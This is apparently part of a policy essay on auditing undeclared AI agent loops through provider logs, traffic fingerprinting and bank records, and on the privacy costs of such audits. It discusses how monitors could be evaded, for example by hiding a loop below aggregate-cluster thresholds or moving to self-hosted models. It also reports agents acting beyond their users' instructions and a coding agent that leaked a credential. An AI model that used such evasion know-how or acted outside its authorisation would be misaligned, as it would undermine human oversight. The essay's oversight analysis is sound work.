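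When the operator will not cooperate, the auditor has to rely on traces the agent leaves elsewhere. Some researchers have tried to recognise agents from encrypted network traffic, where an observer can see the size and timing of packets but not their content. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built a classifier called AgentPrint that counts packets and data volume over short intervals. For instance, a web search followed by a summary produces two bursts of traffic, while image generation produces a wait and then one large burst.

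AgentPrint identified 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the classifier's identifications of an agent that are correct, and *recall*, the share of that agent's actual traffic that it identifies. With precision *P* and recall *R*, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a low value of either lowers the score. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.835 would give 0.866. Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 for each agent and took the average, which gives a rarely used agent the same weight as a popular one.

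The test conditions were favourable. All the traffic in that test came from the 50 agents on which AgentPrint had trained. The researchers also wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main functions, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual question about health behaves much like any chatbot. The score therefore describes how well AgentPrint told known agents apart while they were doing characteristic work. When the researchers added agents it had not seen, the median score stayed above 0.80. Finding a few agents in a company's ordinary web traffic would be harder, for the base-rate reasons given earlier.

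AgentPrint also observes the connection between a user and an agent, but a loop that starts itself at night has no user. An auditor would have to watch the traffic between the harness and the model, which would probably look different from traffic between a user and an agent. If the model ran on the same machine as the harness, there would be no network traffic to watch. Such monitoring would also intrude on everyone else on the network, and Zhang and colleagues present their results as a warning about privacy.

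Websites can observe more, because they receive the agent's requests and can record how it uses a page. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website to compare six web agents with people and with traditional crawlers, which collect pages automatically. The site's tasks were meant to expose differences in how visitors read a page. For example, one button appeared only when the pointer moved over its panel. The researchers recorded the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, and mouse and keyboard activity.

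The classifier identified every type of visitor correctly when it had all of this information. After only three requests, its F1 score was just over 60%. The agents from Anthropic and Google set up their connections in almost the same way, so the classifier could separate them only by how they moved the mouse and pressed keys. A real shop or newspaper would have less control over what visitors did, so the classifier would probably do worse there.

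Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, but in different harnesses, and the classifier could tell them apart, so the fingerprint comes from the harness rather than the model. If an operator replaced a closed model with an open one and kept the same harness, a website might not detect the change. The classifier would also have no examples of a harness that an operator had written privately.

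*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October article for Axios based largely on unnamed sources, reports that major US banks have detected unauthorised agents operating inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' guidelines do not allow. Some agents telephoned call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Morgan Stanley disputes part of this account, saying it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

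The banks know whose account the agent entered, so they hold better evidence of identity than most websites. Even so, one executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether the customer had authorised a particular one. The customer may have built the agent, subscribed to somebody else's or had a password stolen, and a different party would be responsible in each case. The bank's log is unlikely to identify the model in any of these cases.

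A bank's record would be most useful alongside a declaration. If the drafting firm had declared only a drafting aid with no tools, but the record showed that a program had paid the firm's suppliers at three in the morning, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for the harness code. This comparison works even when the model runs on the firm's own machines, as long as the agent does something an outsider can see. It would not reveal an agent that only edited the firm's own files.

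Most US banks already let, or are moving towards letting, agents read account information but not move money. Banks could also refuse agents without identifiers. But requiring identifiers would pressure customers to use a few approved suppliers, so Chan and colleagues propose limiting the requirement to risky services, such as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

### Whether audits would push operators towards open models

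Canale and Soulis warn that an organisation which blocks agents before it can see them pushes people towards less visible channels, such as personal devices. An audit that covered only closed providers could push operators towards open models in the same way, but on a larger scale. An operator could switch to an open model on a hosting service by changing one setting, and would often save money. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek's.

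Displacement would also distort the audit's results, because the operators with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. If the rate of undeclared loops at closed providers fell from 1% to 0.2%, the auditor could not tell from those providers' logs alone whether operators had started to comply or had gone elsewhere.

The effect would probably be modest, at least for a light duty. Customers who use closed models already pay several times as much per token, so they presumably value something about those models, and a ten-minute form is unlikely to change their minds. Switching is also less common than its ease would suggest. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter had used two or more models in the latest month.

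If the rule covered hosts as well, an operator could not avoid it by moving to a hosting service. The operator would have to run the model privately, and Taboga points out that this takes specialised processors, expert staff and monitoring, which only a small part of the market has. Even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity. Small models are much easier to run, so these requirements mainly make it harder to avoid the audit by running the largest models privately.

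The main reply to the displacement argument is that auditing only closed providers still covers the models that matter most. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most capable models were available only through the companies that serve them, and open models were still behind in the 2026 figures. Aguirre, Bengio and their colleagues worry mainly about losing control of highly capable systems. On that view, an undeclared loop on the newest closed model is a greater concern than one on an open model from the previous winter. Auditing closed providers would give regulators between four and ten months to see how operators used each new level of capability before anyone could run it privately.

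That advantage lasts only as long as the gap does, and Taboga does not rule out that a future open model could overtake the closed ones. The advantage also helps little with loops that any recent model can run. A regulator concerned about careless refunds or deleted archives would need to cover hosting services from the start, while one concerned about the most capable systems could reasonably begin with the closed providers.

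Nobody has measured whether a declaration rule would push operators towards open-weight models, because no such rule has been in force. Borri and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the weekly growth of agent traffic on open and on closed models, so there is no sign yet that one is growing at the other's expense. An aggregator could repeat that comparison before and after a declaration rule took effect. It would detect operators who switched to an open model on the same service, but it could not distinguish those who moved to their own hardware from customers who stopped using the service.

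## Privacy and commercial objections to reading usage records

All the audit methods described so far require someone to keep records of what customers send to a model, and the more reliable ones require someone to read a few of those records. Customers and the people whose details appear in their prompts have reasons to object. An auditor who works mainly from counts can address some of these objections, but not all.

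### Other people's data in the prompts

The shop's refund bot sends the model a shopper's name, address, order and complaint. The shopper has dealt only with the shop and may never have heard of the provider. Because the API is stateless, the harness resends these details with every request. A log of full requests therefore holds about four copies after a typical refund, and would hold 410 copies if the details came at the start of a 410-request session.

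The chain of companies can be longer still. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the hosting service Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a note-taking product. The people who wrote those chats were Notion's customers, and an agreement between Fireworks and an auditor would not have involved them.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop is the *controller* of its customers' data because it decides what the data are for. The provider is normally its *processor* and may handle the data only on the shop's documented instructions. If the provider reads requests to enforce its own reporting rule, it is acting for its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that work and needs its own legal ground. It would struggle to justify reading whole conversations just to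 count the requests in them.

The GDPR allows a processor to go beyond its instructions where EU or national law requires it. A statute requiring agents to be declared would therefore give an audit stronger legal support than a clause in a provider's terms, provided the statute required no more data than necessary. Counts and tool names would usually be enough to start with, and few of them reveal anything about the shopper.

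A provider that can match a hash to a customer may still be holding personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. Under that ruling, keyed hashes might not be personal data for an outside auditor who received them without the key or the customer's name.

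### Stolen records

The longer a provider keeps its logs, the more an intruder can steal. An intruder who spent three days inside a provider's systems could copy three days of traffic if the provider stored nothing, but 33 days' worth if it stored 30 days of text. For the drafting firm, with 60,000 requests a day, the theft would grow from 180,000 requests to almost two million.

The security company Dragos showed in November 2026 that this danger is real. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes seeding two million prompts with *canary tokens*, secrets planted so that any use of them reveals that someone has read the prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the secrets included working keys to Amazon cloud accounts with nothing in them and web links that no legitimate system would open. Each secret appeared in only one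 place, so Dragos could trace its use to a particular prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

Attackers used secrets from three hosting providers, none of which knew about the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos had sent about two hundred keys to one provider, one key per request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods. In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests carried zero-data-retention flags.

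These breaches are weaker evidence against audit logs than they first appear. In the largest case, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, before any retention setting could apply. If so, the attacker would have obtained them whether or not the provider kept a log. KBY Technologies points out that this explanation is unconfirmed.

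A smaller theft at Together AI, another hosting service, is a closer parallel to an audit. The company had kept samples of customers' prompts from four days in June and July for authorised software testing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's coding agents then published a credential that opened the private store, and an intruder downloaded the samples. They included five of Dragos's decoy credentials. An auditor would also be storing a sample of requests for a legitimate purpose, and a mistake could expose it in the same way.

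Dragos also found evidence of broken promises. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes an unnamed Chinese AI lab that opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked as zero data retention or no data collection. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

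A customer who reads this could reasonably doubt a provider's assurance that its audit log will contain only hashes. The best available reply is to test that assurance the same way. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that the aggregator is adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continually. OpenRouter has also removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. But a planted secret catches only readers who use it, so a provider that stored every prompt and never opened the links would pass.

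An audit could avoid adding much to the risk by leaving the retention period for text unchanged and keeping only counts and hashes for longer. Only flagged accounts would need their text preserved, until the auditor had decided the case.

### Records demanded in court

A court can order a provider to produce any records it keeps. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order covered business customers of the API unless they had a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but in November Wang ordered it to give the publishers 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. District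 Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October 2026 brief in which the company says its expert found 24 word-for-word copies of articles in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. On OpenAI's figures, almost none of the conversations the court opened to lawyers and experts contained the copying the publishers were looking for.

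Deleting records early does not fully protect a provider. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted conversation logs and, over two years, hid tools that could search them for the publishers' material. A provider that discarded audit records after a lawsuit began could face similar accusations.

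The objection is therefore sound for any audit that creates a new archive of text. It is much weaker against a thin log of details such as session lengths and tool names, because nobody could have used those to count copied articles. Some litigants would still want such a log, such as a former employee trying to prove that a company had replaced a team with a program. Legislators could limit that use. American census law, for example, keeps people's answers out of court unless they consent, because the government wants truthful answers. An operator asked to declare its loops truthfully could expect similar protection.

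### Audits that grow into surveillance

A government that requires every provider to record who is running programs, with which tools and at what hours, can use the resulting system for other purposes. The program that searches logs for long unattended runs could, with a small change to its instructions, search the same logs for journalists' drafts or questions about abortion.

From 2006, a comparable EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. It did not require them to keep what anyone said. The Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. The judges also thought that such records could reveal a great deal about private lives, so keeping only metadata is not enough on its own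 to answer the privacy objection.

A declaration rule could be written more narrowly than that directive. It concerns programs on the business API, so it could leave out consumer chat products. The provider could also reduce each week's log to a few totals per account and delete the rest, as suggested earlier. Even so, many individuals use the API for private projects, and their late-night habits would be in the log until the weekly deletion. No wording can guarantee that a later government will not amend the law, which is a fair reason to prefer designs in which a new query requires a visible change to the software.

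### A provider that competes with its customers

For a company that builds on a model, the standing instructions and tool descriptions are much of the product. A series of requests also shows how the company's harness divides up a task, which steps fail and how the company handles those failures. The company sends all this to a provider that may sell a rival product, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and Google does with Antigravity.

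The customer also depends on the provider for access, and Anthropic has restricted that access for competitors three times. In June 2025 it cut off most of the direct access to Claude models for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through the following month.

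In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access. An Anthropic spokesman told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had breached the company's terms by using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that comparing rival systems was standard industry practice, and pointed out that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

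In January 2026, Claude stopped working in the code editor Cursor for employees of Elon Musk's company xAI. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing this new policy against all its major competitors. Unlike the other two explanations, this one was second-hand.

These explanations include no claim that Anthropic copied anything from its customers' requests. The Windsurf decision followed press reports about a takeover, and Anthropic did not explain how it had learned what OpenAI's staff were doing. The cases give more reason to worry about a provider's leverage over its customers than about theft of ideas. A provider that can suspend customers for undeclared loops has a neutral-sounding reason to suspend a rival, and the rival may be unable to show that other customers ran such loops without penalty.

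The provider already has to receive every request to answer it, so an audit adds to the secrecy risk only through longer storage and more readers. The provider could allow only staff who have no part in product development to read the records, and log each time they open a customer's text. To limit the provider's leverage over competitors, an outside body could decide on suspensions, and the provider could publish how many competitors and non-competitors it had penalised. Competitors would presumably still prefer that an outsider read their prompts.

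### Who bears the cost

Declaring an agent might take ten minutes, but answering a wrong flag takes much longer. In the example with 200,000 customers, the detector wrongly flagged 3,960. Suppose each of them spends half an hour answering the automated query, and a tenth of them each spend another 16 hours collecting code and approval logs because their first answer didn't settle the matter. Together they would spend about 8,300 hours, or more than four and a half working years, responding to wrong flags.

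The burden would be greatest for small firms. Sixteen hours is a fifth of a two-person company's working week, but 0.2% of the week at a company with 200 staff. Small companies are also less likely to have a lawyer who can say whether the rule covers a program. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. A declaration rule would require far less than the Act, but how much less would depend on how it was drafted.

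Exempting small firms by headcount would be a mistake, since one person can run a large loop and a large company can put its program in a small subsidiary. Basing the exemption on what the program can do would be safer. The provider could also fill in most of the form from its own records and leave the operator to correct it. Wrong flags hurt customers, though, so a provider that flags carelessly should perhaps have to partly compensate them.

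The Dragos findings suggest that customers who moved to a less closely watched host for privacy might end up with less of it. According to The Hacker News, sellers on one marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected whatever came through. One seller, apparently working from home in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed in login attempts by hand. Customers may not know they have moved. Another router had been forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling anyone, though its operator told Dragos that it had since stopped.

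### A record-keeper with an interest in the result

The provider that keeps the log also earns money from the loops it would report. If it makes two cents on each request, the 16,400 daily requests on the drafting firm's third key bring in about $120,000 a year. A provider that reported the firm promptly could lose the account to a competitor that looked less carefully. It could also be too quick to report customers it wants to drop.

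Providers have reasons to be honest. If a large undeclared loop caused an accident, investigators would examine the provider, and the enforcement against outside harnesses shows that providers act quickly when traffic costs them money. But a provider has no reason to look for a loop that causes no trouble and whose operator pays full price. Customers, regulators and competitors would have grounds to doubt a report that nobody else could check.

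### Designs that limit what anyone has to read or trust

The usual replies to these objections are technical or institutional. Several are already in use, though none of them for finding undeclared loops.

| Design | Where it was in use by December 2026 | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and counts first, content only after a flag | Billing, and short-lived fingerprints for diagnosing repeated input | Routine audits for loops |
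| Aggregate analysis | Anthropic's studies of how people use its models | Estimates of how common undeclared loops are |
| Independent auditors | Companies' security controls; large online platforms in the EU | Access to usage records to check declarations |
| Secure computing environments | Private inference at several small providers; tests at OpenAI | A counting program that runs where nobody can read the requests |
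| Tamper-evident logs | Website certificates; records of the code behind some private inference | Usage records |

Starting with hashes and counts is the most cost-effective answer to the privacy objections, because the provider already has most of the fields it would need. However, the provider would still control the log, and the last steps of a disputed case would still require someone to read text or code.

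#### Aggregate analysis and the rare deployment

Anthropic's tool Clio, described in a December 2024 paper of the same name, lets staff study usage without reading conversations. Claude first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude gives each cluster a title and a description. Clio then discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, Claude checks the rest for private information, and staff see only the clusters that pass.

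The minimum size protects customers because a cluster containing only one account describes that account's business, however carefully Claude words the description. It also removes what an auditor is looking for, as in Anthropic's study of tool calls. With a minimum of five accounts, for example, Clio would discard the cluster if four of a provider's 200,000 customers ran the same unusual kind of loop. The drafting firm's third key would send 492,000 requests in 30 days, but Clio would also discard a cluster containing only those requests, because a single account falls below the minimum however many requests it sends.

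The loop may instead end up in a larger cluster that Clio keeps. Suppose 500 accounts with an autonomy score of 3 use a model for server maintenance, and so does one account with a score of 9. The cluster's average is 3.01, so nobody could tell from the published data that it includes the unusual account.

No clever choice of the minimum solves this. *Differential privacy*, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, shows why. It requires that replacing one customer's data should change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Let *s* be the chance that a detector flags a customer who runs an undeclared loop, and *f* the chance that it flags the same customer without one. The standard then requires both

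*s* ≤ *e*^ε *f*  and  1 − *f* ≤ *e*^ε (1 − *s*).

At ε = 1, which is fairly strong protection, a detector that catches 90% of offenders must satisfy 1 − *f* ≤ 2.72 × 0.1, or about 27%, so it would have to flag at least 73% of innocent customers. Reducing that to the 2% in the earlier example would require an ε of at least 3.8, which lets one customer's data make a result 45 times as likely. Clio does not use this standard, but it faces the same conflict because a private statistic should hardly depend on any one customer's data, while a finding against a customer must depend on that customer's data.

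It therefore makes sense to use the two methods for different questions. An aggregate tool can estimate how common long unattended runs are and which industries have them. A separate program has to count runs account by account, under tighter rules about who sees the result. The provider could also publish how many clusters the aggregate tool discarded and what share of requests they contained. An auditor would then know whether the published clusters covered nearly all the traffic (if the discarded share was 0.1%, for example) or missed a good deal of it (if the share was 15%), without learning whose traffic was missing.

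An operator who spreads a loop over many accounts to hide it makes it easier for Clio to show. Five accounts would meet the minimum in this example even if one person owned them all. Anthropic found a search-engine spam network in this way because its accounts used similar prompts, although no single conversation had broken the rules. The company lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results of such safety investigations.

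#### Outside auditors and sealed machines

An *independent auditor* could check the provider's counts and decide disputed cases. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their duties. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays shares some of the provider's conflict of interest, so a regulator might appoint the auditor and charge all providers a fee. Customers would have to trust one more organisation with their secrets, unless the auditor worked only on the provider's premises or never saw the text.

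*Secure computing environments*, machines whose hardware hides their contents from the company that runs them, might make that possible. The hardware signs a certificate, called an *attestation*, that identifies exactly which code is running. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a customer's program can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and an auditor can later compare the certificate with fingerprints of the published code.

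Some providers use these machines to sell *private inference*, in which they run a model on requests they cannot read. An ordinary audit would fail because the provider would have no text to hand over. But the code inside the machine could count unattended requests and release only the totals. Anyone could read the counting program, and any change to what it counted would change the certificate. This is the best technical answer to the fear that an audit will become surveillance, and it would also protect a customer's methods from a competing provider.

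The record of private inference in November 2026 gives reason for caution. Phala, a provider whose business depends on these machines, had a breach on a server running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. At another provider, NEAR AI, the machine worked as designed, but an intruder exploited a flaw in the model-serving software inside it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including confidential ones.

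Outside reviewers came close to preventing the second breach. According to Miller, the company teemoon, which reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software from July onward, noted in August that certain control routes needed no password, but it missed two other flaws that let the intruder reach those routes and run code. Miller also reports that four volunteer reviews, one of them his own, missed a weakness in the reseller Venice's encryption. He knows of only one professional audit of the software these services share, from 2025. A certificate shows only which code is running, so someone competent still has to read that code. The market for private inference is also still small. Miller estimates that providers using such machines handle 0.5% or less of the tokens on OpenRouter, although OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technique.

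#### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A *tamper-evident log* deals with the provider's interest in the result. Each entry contains a hash of the record together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record and H is the hash function. If the provider alters record 1 next month, *h*₁ changes, and so does every hash after it. The provider sends the newest hash to the auditor each night, so if it later deletes a week of records, its final hash will no longer match the auditor's copy. A tree-shaped version lets the auditor check one record without receiving the others. For a day with 60,000 requests, the proof needs only 16 hashes. Companies that issue security certificates for websites have published the certificates in logs of this type for years.

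The technique protects a record only after the provider has written it. If the provider never recorded a loop, or recorded a false number, its log would still be consistent. Test requests from accounts that the provider does not recognise would catch random omissions. If the provider leaves out 1% of requests, 299 test requests give a 95% chance that at least one will be missing from the log, by the same formula as for random audits. They would not detect a provider that left out only one favoured customer's requests.

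An auditor can check whether a provider has left usage out of its log by adding up the logged tokens for each customer and comparing the total with the bill. A provider that wants to be paid for an agent loop has to count the tokens somewhere, and the customer's bank has a record of the payment. To hide a profitable loop, the provider would have to falsify its accounts as well as its log, which is a more serious offence and one that financial auditors already look for.
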